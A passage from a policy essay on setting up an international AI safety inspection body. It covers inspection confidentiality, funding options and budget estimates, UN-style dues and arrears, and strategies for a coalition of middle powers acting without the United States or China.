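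The United States is unlikely to let a Chinese official read Anthropic's training methods, or China to let an American official read DeepSeek's. Teams from third countries could inspect them instead. A specialist from the rival state could examine the team's inspection method and equipment beforehand without seeing the company's data. Both states would have to trust the team, so each should be able to reject a limited number of the team's members.

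Even within the body, only a few people should have access to each file. If each person with access has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the file in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%, with 40 readers and about 4% with eight. Real leaks aren't independent, because one stolen password can expose every file, so the body should also keep each developer's files on a separate system.

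Board members would see the inspectors' conclusions and how strong the evidence for them is, but not training methods, dangerous test questions or the names of employees who had talked to inspectors, so they would sometimes have to vote without seeing the evidence. Two reviewers from different countries, neither of them the developer's home state, could read the full file and tell the board in writing whether it supports the inspectors' conclusions.

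## Paying for the body with public money

The safety body would need money every year, and any large funder could threaten to stop paying. The main reason for proposing public money is that a developer might do this after a bad test result. But governments withhold money too. In 2026, late payments by their largest members nearly left both the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) without cash.

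### Should developers pay?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported levels just under the legal limit when the true levels were above it. For about half of 473 factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories began to pollute less.

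The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid. It also gives some support to charging developers, because the trouble in Gujarat came from factories choosing their own auditors and paying them directly. If a law fixed a levy on developers and put the money in a common pool, no developer could cut its bill by complaining about an inspector. The European Union already charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for their own supervision, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Under an international treaty, companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into a fund for the victims of tanker spills.

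Public money is the better main source of funding, although it is not the only one that can make a body independent. Perhaps ten companies would pay most of a levy, and nearly all of them would prefer lighter inspections. Governments have more varied interests, and most have no frontier developer to protect. The drawback of government funding is that the United States and China would together owe 42% of the bill under the UN's usual formula.

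### What the body would cost

Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its funding is fairly secure. DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* lists £240 million for it in a research settlement that runs to 2030, and the October 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The technology industry's trade association, techUK, had asked for an increase, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026), so companies don't always oppose more funding for the body that examines them.

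Australia's institute averages about a sixteenth as much over its first four years, and gets A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30, according to Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. Singapore's gets around A$11 million a year, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre.

At the other extreme, some people want to build a joint laboratory modelled on CERN. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, estimates in *Building CERN for AI* that a European version would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. About €25 billion of that would go on data centres. Much of this spending would recur, because AI chips last about four years on average.

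| Body | Yearly budget | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million, before the 2026 addition | British government |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | About A$7.5 million on average | Australian government |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | €439 million proposed for 2026, including €172 million for verification | Member states, by formula |
| Chemical weapons inspectorate (OPCW) | About €85 million | Member states, by formula |
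| CERN | About CHF 1.3 billion | Member states, by national income |
| UN climate panel (IPCC) | About CHF 10 million or less | Mostly voluntary gifts from governments |
| Proposed European "CERN for AI" | €10–12 billion in each of the first three years | The EU, governments and companies |

The climate panel is cheap because its scientists write the reports unpaid. A body that tests models can't rely on unpaid work. The budget below covers 300 staff to test models, inspect developers and draft standards, but not a joint laboratory.

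| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 200 people at $300,000 each, including pensions and insurance | $60 million |
| Other staff | 100 lawyers, auditors and administrators at $180,000 each | $18 million |
| Former inspectors | 20 at a time, on $200,000 each while they may not work for developers | $4 million |
| Computation | 30 models at 500,000 chip-hours each, plus 5 million chip-hours for research, at $3 an hour | $60 million |
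| Secure premises | A $150 million building spread over 15 years, plus $15 million a year for guards, power and cyber defence | $25 million |
| Travel | 50 travelling or resident inspectors at $100,000 each | $5 million |
| Biological tests | 10 trials at national institutes, at $1 million each | $10 million |
| Contingency | 10% of the items above | $18 million |
| **Total** | | **$200 million** |

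OpenAI pays roughly $3 per chip-hour to review its own possible incidents. The body's whole computing budget would cover only four months of that review.

Computation is also the least certain cost. Tests get more expensive as models take on longer tasks, and a thorough search for hidden abilities needs many attempts. If the body needed five times as many chip-hours, its total cost would rise to about $464 million. Even without that increase, the total is more than twice the British institute's regular budget and close to what the nuclear agency spends on verification.

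### Where the money could come from

**A levy on developers** could easily raise US$200 million, about 1% of the US$19 billion that OpenAI alone spent on research and development in 2025, according to ADM+S. Deciding what to tax is harder. A charge on each declared training run would give developers a reason to hide runs or understate their size, and inspectors depend on those declarations. A charge on total AI spending would do less damage because it wouldn't depend on what developers declared about each run.

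Income from a levy would also rise and fall with the industry. If the body's findings led governments to slow AI development, its income might drop just when they wanted more checks. Developers could lobby over the rate every time it came up for review. And if each developer's home government collected the levy, it could withhold the money during a dispute, so the body would still depend on governments.

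**An endowment** would be the steadiest source of income. At a withdrawal rate of 4% a year, the body would need $5 billion, and nobody could cut off its income over a finding. The founding donors would have most of their influence at the start, when they wrote the rules. Afterwards, members would have little control over a body that wasted its money. The fund would also have to avoid shares in AI developers and chip makers, which make up a large part of most broad stock market funds. But the main obstacle is that governments, some of which struggle to pay one year's dues on time, would have to pay 25 years of costs in advance.

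Philanthropists could fund an interim body before any treaty enters into force. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) proposes that one or more donors give tens of millions of dollars for the first three years. The institution would gather 50 to 60 experts in one place to help governments write compatible rules, and would plan for a successor, probably within the UN. A budget of $50 million would provide about $300,000 per expert per year, with almost nothing left for computation. Such a body could draft reporting forms and train inspectors, but it would have no legal right to see a developer's models.

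Harris and Deb's main precedent is Ted Turner's 1997 pledge of $1 billion to UN causes, made while the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues. UN officials kept control over how the organisation used Turner's money. Their other, more worrying example is the Gates Foundation, which gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018–19, more than any government except the United States.

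Harris and Deb accept that donors' power needs checks. Deb worked for a philanthropic organisation and so had a professional interest in the idea. AI safety also has a particular problem because two of its largest donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. An interim body could refuse money from anyone with a stake in a developer and limit each donor to a tenth of its budget, though raising the money would then take longer.

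**Voluntary gifts from governments and companies** are the least steady source of money for permanent work, and they let donors choose which projects survive. According to the IAEA, about a quarter of the resources in its 2025 plan were for activities without assured funding. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests OpenAI's models. The fund pays for outside research, and the gift is small compared with the institute's budget, so it probably hasn't affected any test. The safety body should still refuse gifts from developers, because an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether a larger gift had affected a test.

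**Assessed contributions**, the payments that members owe under an agreed formula, are the best main source. A government that doesn't pay breaks a legal obligation, and the body can plan several years ahead. The charter could divide the bill as follows:

member's share = member's UN rate ÷ sum of all members' UN rates

The UN rate is the percentage of the UN's regular budget that the General Assembly assigns to a country. It depends mainly on national income, with relief for poorer countries, and ranges from 0.001% to 22%. The rates of the safety body's members would add up to 100% if every UN member joined, 78% without the United States, and 58% without the United States and China.

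| Member | UN rate | Everyone joins | Without the United States | Without the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | $44.0 million | – | – |
| China | 20% | $40.0 million | $51.3 million | – |
| Japan | 6.93% | $13.9 million | $17.8 million | $23.9 million |
| Germany | 5.69% | $11.4 million | $14.6 million | $19.6 million |
| United Kingdom | 3.99% | $8.0 million | $10.2 million | $13.8 million |
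| A country at the minimum rate | 0.001% | $2,000 | $2,560 | $3,450 |

Each remaining member would pay 28% more without the United States, and 72% more without both the United States and China. Rich countries could afford this, but a much smaller group would find it harder. The UN rates of the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control total only about 18%, so Germany would pay nearly a third of the bill, or around $63 million, which is still less than Britain spends on its own institute.

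Drafters could consider two ways the IAEA adapts the UN's rates. IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets the United States' basic rate at 25% and multiplies most other members' UN rates by about 0.96 so that the total is 100%. For many years the agency has also "shielded" poorer members from part of the cost of nuclear inspections, though it is phasing out that relief over periods of up to 25 years. A country without a frontier AI developer could reasonably ask for similar relief from the cost of inspecting developers in other countries.

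The biggest payer can do the most harm by withholding its money, whether or not it has extra votes. For this reason, Sweden's prime minister, Olof Palme, suggested in 1985 that the UN cap any country's share at 10%. If the safety body capped shares at 15% and everyone joined, the United States and China would pay $30 million each. Other members would pay about 21% more than in the first case, so Germany would pay $13.7 million instead of $11.4 million. For most of them, that would be a fairly cheap way to reduce the two powers' influence over the budget.

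### Late payment and withdrawal

On 1 July 2026 the UN's controller told reporters that the organisation had no cash beyond August, according to The Straits Times' *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* (2026). The United States owed the regular budget about $2 billion, including debts from earlier years, and China owed about $430 million. Both made large payments in September. By the end of that month 141 countries had paid in full, and one member owed more than 90% of the $1.46 billion still unpaid, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026).

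The nuclear agency had the same trouble that summer. In June, the European Union warned the agency's board in *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members had not yet paid. The United States and China together owe 45% of the agency's budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026).

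A safety body with the same payers would probably have the same problem. It would spend $16.7 million a month. If everyone joined and all members except the United States and China paid in January, it would have $116 million, enough to last until the end of July. To operate for a full year without the two countries' money, it would need a reserve of $84 million. Members could build that reserve by paying 14% extra each year for three years.

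Spending cuts don't solve the problem. The UN abolished about 2,900 posts at the start of 2026, but as *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) points out, a smaller budget doesn't make members pay what they already owe. Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed another small cut for 2027, though Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) reports that efficiency savings won't be enough to end the cash crisis.

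The UN's shortage grew worse because a rule required it to return unspent money to its members even when some of them had not paid. The president of the General Assembly complained about this rule in Capital FM's *UN General Assembly President warns of deep UN liquidity crisis* (2026). Suppose a body has a budget of $200 million, receives $160 million and spends $150 million. Under such a rule, it could owe its members $50 million in refunds with only $10 million in the bank. The General Assembly voted on 30 June to change the rule for a four-year trial. The safety body should refund only money it has received, and only when its reserve is full.

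Some late payment is deliberate. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, said in August that he didn't find it illogical for Washington to withhold money from a UN it was unhappy with, though he stressed that the dues were an obligation. He also said that no other top contributor was offering to cover the American share, according to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*. Grossi was seeking to become UN secretary-general and had a reason to be tactful about the United States, but the UN's history supports his point about withholding. After years of American arrears, the General Assembly agreed in 2000 to cut the maximum share for any one country from 25% to 22%.

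Withdrawal is a more direct threat. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the climate panel. The US withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect the same month. The US had given the required year's notice but had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025. In September Trump told the General Assembly that he had saved more than $1 billion by cutting UN bureaucracy, according to a White House account in Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026).

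Being useful to Washington would not necessarily protect the safety body's funding. Washington has reportedly limited funding to two nonproliferation agencies whose work, according to the State Department, directly advances American national security (Stricker, 2026).

The charter can't force a government to pay its dues, but it can make withholding them less damaging. Members could pay each year's dues before the year begins and commit to a long first period. CFG notes that CERN's members commit to at least seven years. A large power may not care about losing its vote over arrears, so the parties should also decide in advance what the body will cut first. If urgent warnings and inspections are cut last, a government can't easily stop an investigation by withholding its dues.

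### Staff, chips and access to models

Experienced researchers at the leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year, mostly in shares. A UN agency normally has to use a common salary scale, which is set by comparison with the US federal civil service. The safety body should therefore stay outside that pay system, even if it has other ties to the UN. Doubling spending on its 50 hardest-to-find specialists, from $300,000 to $600,000 each, would add $15 million a year, or about 8% of the budget.

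Salary isn't decisive for everyone. The AI Security Institute's chief technology officer used to work at OpenAI, and between them, its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. The institute describes itself as a startup inside government, and its staff can work on models that the public hasn't seen. CFG contrasts the institute with the EU's AI Office, which has struggled to attract well-known leaders and technical staff and had particular trouble hiring a lead scientific adviser. An employer that hires slowly can lose good candidates who would have accepted the pay.

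Money for chips won't remove the body's dependence on developers. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is reasonable for a lab that doesn't judge those companies. A safety body funded the same way would get most of its resources from developers it inspected, and they could decline to renew the credits after a critical report.

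Even a well-funded body would have to run some tests on developers' own chips, because the weights of unreleased models would often have to stay on the developers' premises. The charter should therefore require developers to set aside a fixed amount of computing time for each covered model, and the body should pay for it at a published rate. Developers then couldn't offer the time as a favour or claim that they had no chips to spare. For open models and its own research, the body could use public supercomputers in at least two member countries, so that no single country could cut off its access.

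A large budget may now help an institute get access to AI models. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Pearls and Irritations), an Australian MP argues that Britain got to test Anthropic's Mythos model early because it funds its institute so well, while Australia did not get the chance. Money is probably only part of the reason, since the British institute is also older and works closely with the intelligence services. Under a charter, Australia would be entitled to the results of such tests whatever it spent at home. It would still need a few specialists of its own to understand them, and its institute had only A$3.5 million for its first financial year, according to AAP's *AI on a budget*.

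## Starting when the United States or China stays out

Even if thirty governments ratified the charter and funded the safety body well, its inspectors might see very little of frontier AI development, because American and Chinese companies do nearly all of it. The US government rejects global governance of AI as a form of centralised control. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The Chinese government supports oversight through the UN, but it is building its own organisation in Shanghai and did not sign the Call for Control. Other countries can wait for both powers, perhaps for many years, or start without them and give each a reason to join later.

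### China's position and its signatures

At the Security Council meeting where Michael Kratsios rejected a global regulator, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for a "consensus-based global governance framework" at an early date. Fu also attacked Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to make technology supply chains less dependent on China. He called such groups small, exclusive circles that force countries to pick sides. Lagardien (2026), in *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour*, quotes the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warning that "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

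President Xi Jinping spoke in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after the WAICO signing ceremony. He presented the organisation as China's answer to a call from developing countries, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He wanted AI to stay under human control. He also opposed stretching national security to cover more of AI, and offered developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports. For Beijing, then, governing AI means sharing its benefits and leaving each country free to choose its suppliers, as well as preventing accidents.

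The agreements China has signed are consistent with the part about cooperation. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and WAICO's founding agreement in July 2026. The WAICO agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). China also joined Russia, Iran, Kazakhstan and five other states in a declaration on AI cooperation, which appears in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

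There is much less evidence that China would accept disclosure. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor WAICO's announced aims would require a Chinese developer to show a foreign inspector anything. China also stayed out of the Call for Control, even though it calls on UN members to explore an institution close to what Fu requested. At home, the government regulates AI tightly, with algorithm registries and mandatory labels on AI-generated content, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Chinese officials therefore already collect information from developers, and under a charter they would share some of it.

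China has a serious reason to hesitate, because a list of its data centres and the chips in them would help the United States enforce its export controls. The United States tightened those controls just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China does accept foreign inspectors when other countries accept them too, for instance at its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Drafters could easily test its position by first offering it the incident rules, in a text open to every UN member, and leaving chip declarations until the United States accepts them as well. If China refused even that, an objection to exclusive groups would no longer explain its refusal.

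### Four ways to begin

A founding coalition could start with willing middle powers, the G20, a deal between the United States and China that others join, or the existing network of AI safety institutes.

| Route | First step | Second step | Third step | Where it would stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle powers | Experts from the Call's signatories draft a treaty text | Eight states ratify, and others apply the incident rules provisionally | Members make sales of covered models conditional on disclosure | A developer refuses, and members must choose between backing down and risking American tariffs |
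| G20 | Negotiators agree on an outline by March 2027 | Members accept common formats for tests and reports | Leaders sign in Manchester, and each country passes a law | Principles have to become legal duties |
| US–China deal | The two governments define an incident and open an alert channel | They run the same tests on their own models and compare results | They open the agreement to other countries | One side has to let the other check a result |
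| Network of institutes | Institutes adopt one format for tests and incidents | Parliaments give them a legal right to test models before release | Members set up a joint office with assessed contributions | A home government forbids its companies to share a model |

Middle powers have gone ahead without the United States before. After the United States disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals court, other members, including China and the EU, set up a substitute. By September 2026, it had 62 participants, covering over 60% of world trade (McLoone, 2026, *Cambodia Joins WTO Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*).

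An AI charter would give states a reason to join early if only parties could take decisions at its first conference, as under the new treaty on the high seas. That treaty entered into force in January 2026 after 60 ratifications, and its first conference is in January 2027. allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026) warns that 32 African states will have no say over rules on finance, data and reporting unless they ratify by 12 December.

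But a charter needs information from companies that mostly work in the United States, whereas two countries can settle a trade dispute without US involvement. The coalition would also be open to pressure from both the United States and China. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call in September. In November, they joined the United States and six other countries in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa have signed the Call and joined WAICO. Any of these six countries might prefer a weak charter to a quarrel with a powerful partner.

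The coalition could reduce its dependence by building models itself. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) proposes an international frontier laboratory for middle powers, modelled on the European aircraft maker that challenged Boeing. The laboratory would give members another supplier if American companies left their markets, but it would take years to build and cost far more than the safety body. The safety body would also have to inspect a laboratory that its members owned.

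The G20 already includes both the United States and China. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, would like the G20 or the G7 to take up the Call because he considers them more focused than the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. However, the G20 normally works by consensus and has no permanent staff. Its leaders still adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025, although the United States boycotted the summit and Argentina quit the negotiations, according to Mohan (2025) in *India's message clear, trade should be trusted*. Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* says the declaration shows growing agreement that AI should serve development.

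A G20 text without the United States would still be useful because it could bring in China and India, neither of which signed the Call. In Johannesburg, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a global AI compact under which systems that affect people's lives, security or trust would have to be auditable.

The United States and China have made some progress between themselves. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November and to set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Shenzhen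 the two presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". Bessent told CNBC that they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

VOA reported that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the alert channel was still not working and officials relied mainly on calling one another. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out that the two governments have not defined an incident. The Cold War hotline worked because Washington and Moscow both knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The charter's incident table could define one for AI. But without a wider agreement, other countries would have no right to hear what Washington and Beijing told each other, even when an AI agent was inside a hospital in one of those countries.

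The institutes have the staff and tests, but a foreign government can cut off their access to models. The White House told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's institute until American testers had confirmed that the models did not threaten American systems, according to the Armenian site Mitk.am. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* noted reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. A British law giving the institute a right of access might only have left the companies with conflicting orders from the two governments.

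The best way to start is for willing middle powers to draft and ratify a charter, because neither the United States nor China could easily stop them. National institutes could run the charter's tests until the safety body had staff. The G20 could spread the common reporting forms, and the US–China channel could carry urgent warnings. Neither would have to produce a treaty to do this.

### What the coalition could withhold

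Members could pass laws barring the sale of a covered model in their markets unless its developer has made the charter's disclosures. A developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou would then have to comply to sell in Sydney, even if its own government had not joined. EU law already works this way for models sold in the EU.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a broader version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would check whether each state had adopted and enforced adequate rules, then certify the whole jurisdiction. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those jurisdictions.

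Certifying states suits a small body, because the body would audit only a few dozen regulators and leave them to deal with companies. It also gives companies a reason to lobby their own government to join. But a careful developer would lose its foreign customers if its government refused to join. The charter should therefore let a developer from an uncertified country qualify by making the disclosures itself and accepting inspection under a contract.

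The force of this threat depends on how much developers earn in the coalition's markets. No major developer publishes its AI revenue for each signatory of the Call, but a rough estimate is possible. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about half of its 2024 revenue outside the United States. Suppose American developers earn the same share from AI abroad, almost none of it in China, and that other countries' spending follows their UN budget rates. The countries other than the United States and China pay 58% of the UN's regular budget, so

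coalition's share of revenue = 50% × coalition's UN rates ÷ 58%.

| Coalition | Combined UN rates | Estimated share of an American developer's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 countries that launched the Call | 18% | 16% |
| The same, with the rest of the EU | About 30% | 26% |
| The same, with Britain and Japan as well | About 41% | 35% |

If developers earned only 30% of their AI revenue abroad, the Call's countries would account for 9%. Alphabet mostly sells advertising, so its figures may be a poor guide to an AI company whose main customers are American businesses. The estimate also excludes Chinese developers. They earn much of their money at home and release many of their best models as open weights, which are free to download and which customs rules can do little to restrict.

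A company would probably not give up a sixth of its revenue to avoid filing documents it already writes for California and the EU, but it might to keep inspectors away from an unreleased model. The EU's participation as a bloc matters most, because its members share one market and Germany could not easily exclude a model that France admitted.

Excluding a model would also hurt the coalition's own businesses and hospitals, so developers may doubt that members would do it. Smaller penalties are more believable. Members could start with fines, then stop government purchases, then bar new customers, and remove a model from the market only if all these measures failed.

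### The risk of American retaliation

The United States could treat these conditions as a trade barrier. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows it to impose tariffs on a country if it finds that the country's rules unfairly burden American commerce. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada later signed the Call, so one member of the coalition has already given in to US trade pressure.

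For some members, tariffs could cost far more than running the safety body. If joining the charter gave a country a 20% chance of facing a tariff that would cost it $1.5 billion a year, the expected cost would be $300 million a year, more than the body's whole budget of $200 million. The higher dues members would pay without the United States and China would be small by comparison.

Members can make American retaliation less likely in several ways. The duties should apply equally to American, Chinese and domestic developers, and the first disclosures should match what California and New York already require. Members should start enforcing the duties on the same day, so that the US government would have to punish many countries at once. They could also agree in advance not to sign separate deals that exempt American companies. These steps would give little protection against a president who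 dislikes the charter itself, and the US government could also order its companies not to comply.

### Duties that wait for other states

Governments that fear being the only ones to disclose can make some duties conditional. In an example with two states, each has one frontier developer and gains 4 points from seeing the other's disclosures. A state loses 1 point by disclosing if both disclose, and 3 points if it discloses alone, because its rival then learns from it without disclosing anything in return.

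| | B discloses | B stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −3, B gets 4 |
| **A stays closed** | A gets 4, B gets −3 | Both get 0 |

Whatever A does, B does better by staying closed, and the same is true for A. Both therefore end up with 0, although each would get 3 if both disclosed. Now suppose a treaty binds each state only once the other has joined. B can no longer see A's disclosures without making its own, so it does better by joining, which gives it 3 points instead of 0.

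B might still join and cheat. If inspectors caught B with probability *p*, and A then closed its own developer so that both got 0, B would average 4 × (1 − *p*) points by cheating. B gets 3 points by being honest, so it scores higher by being honest when *p* is above 25%.

The numbers change if A is far ahead. A might then gain only 2 points from B's disclosures and would lose 3 by making its own, even if B reciprocated. Joining would leave A a point worse off, so it would stay out. Trump used this reasoning after the September summit, as The Irish Times reports: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Reciprocity alone won't persuade a country in that position to join. Access to foreign markets might, and so might a frightening incident that made other countries' warnings more valuable.

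Drafters have to be careful about which duties they make conditional on other countries joining. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can enter into force only after 44 named states ratify it. The United States and China are among those that have not, so it is still not in force 30 years later. An entry-into-force rule based on countries' share of the world's AI computation would probably give the United States a veto too.

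The skeleton charter avoids this by requiring eight ratifications, including two from states with frontier developers. Britain and France could be those two states, through Google DeepMind and Mistral, if the annex defined "frontier developer" broadly enough. Most duties should start once the eight have ratified. The duty to open state data centres to inspectors could wait until both the United States and China had joined, because before then it would be a heavy burden on members, who would learn little about the two countries that matter most.

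Duties could also take effect when a model crosses a capability threshold. For example, if two national institutes found that a model could carry out a complete cyberattack without help, members would have to meet within three days and begin weekly incident reports. This lets governments accept duties that they hope never to need. But the measurements can vary widely, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol did, so the charter should use several tests and let a serious incident activate the duties as well. Members might not be able to test a model from a developer outside the coalition until its release, months after the developer had begun to use it.

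### The diplomacy before Manchester

Britain has been trying to get the United States and China to agree on one text. On 22 September Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). He announced an AI partnership with the US military the same day.

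His government seems unsure how far it can go without Washington. It wants international cooperation but worries that formal agreements would alienate the White House, a person familiar with its thinking said in the account carried by Mitk.am. Britain also joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at the 2025 Paris AI summit. Wendy Hall, who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, fears that France, Canada and the EU will push Britain aside if they can.

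Burnham is also courting Beijing. He told The Economist that he would very much like Xi to come to Manchester, according to Інше ТВ's *Британія не буде запрошувати Путіна на на G20* (2026).

Officials put the Manchester Compact together in a hurry, according to a Politico account that enikos.gr relays in Greek. Burnham and his team were still working on its four principles over the weekend before he presented them to MPs on 30 November. That Saturday he called Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. One source told Politico that a large cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions the week before had convinced him the matter was serious.

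Some British officials now expect to seek agreement first on technical standards, which AI companies could largely supervise themselves, and later on a formal global agreement to regulate AI. Politico expects the United States, China or both to resist the global agreement. A senior figure familiar with the discussions described the approach as almost a coalition of the willing. If only the standards stage succeeded, Britain would have produced another set of voluntary commitments.

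The timetable is slow for a problem that Burnham calls urgent. He takes over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami in December, but officials expect no separate session on AI there. Country negotiators will meet in December or January and again in March, when they usually settle the outline of what leaders will sign. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. A Labour MP complained to Politico that neither the Chinese nor the US government knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs a cross-party parliamentary group on AI, said the four principles needed much more work.

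Britain could use the Miami summit, where Trump and Xi may hold their fourth meeting of the year, to ask for a shared definition of a serious incident. The definition would work for the US–China alert channel, the Call and the Compact, and it would not require anyone to accept a global regulator.

### Rival blocs

If each initiative writes its own rules, the world could end up with separate rules for America's partners, WAICO's members and the Call's signatories. WAICO is growing, with Vietnam, Iran, Brunei, Togo and Sudan signing its founding agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). India has joined Pax Silica but not WAICO or the Call.

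Governments split in a similar way over cyberattacks. A UN expert group agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015, then deadlocked in 2017. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two separate groups, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States. According to The Indian Express, both reaffirmed the same 11 norms in 2021, and the UN body that succeeded the Russian-sponsored group still can't make binding rules. The two groups did not contradict each other, but governments took years to return to what they had agreed in 2015.

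A split over AI could do more damage. One bloc might require a report whenever an agent enters another organisation's systems, while a second requires one only after physical harm. An agent from the second bloc could then steal files from a ministry in the first without its developer having to report the theft to anyone. Each bloc might also forbid its members to share test results with the other, so both would have to find the same fault separately. Developers could train their riskiest models wherever the rules were weakest.

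The charter should let its members also belong to WAICO or Pax Silica, and accept another bloc's report that contains the same information. Its contact points should send urgent warnings to every country, including those that have refused to join. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa could press for the same incident form inside WAICO.

### What a charter without both powers could still do

Members would get faster warnings of incidents. OpenAI sells its products in Australia, so the Australian government could make incident reports a condition of those sales. In a case like the Medicare breach, the company would have to notify the government within 72 hours of suspecting a breach. The US government would have little reason to forbid a report about an attack on an ally's health service.

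The safety body could also test any model that was on sale or free to download, without permission from its developer's government. That includes Chinese open-weight models, which many businesses in Asia, Africa and Latin America use. It could inspect developers and data centres in member countries, train staff, and find out which parts of the annexes don't work. The nuclear test ban treaty shows that this kind of preparation can be worthwhile. The treaty has never been in force, but its supporters built a worldwide network of monitoring stations that detected North Korea's nuclear tests.

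The coalition would know least about unreleased models in American and Chinese laboratories. In the earlier example, a developer starts using a model internally in January and puts it on sale in April. Regulators in member countries would probably receive the draft system card in March, because the company would want to sell the model there. They might not receive the January notice of internal use, because the American or Chinese government could forbid the company to send it. They would also have no way to find a model that a company or an army never intended to sell.
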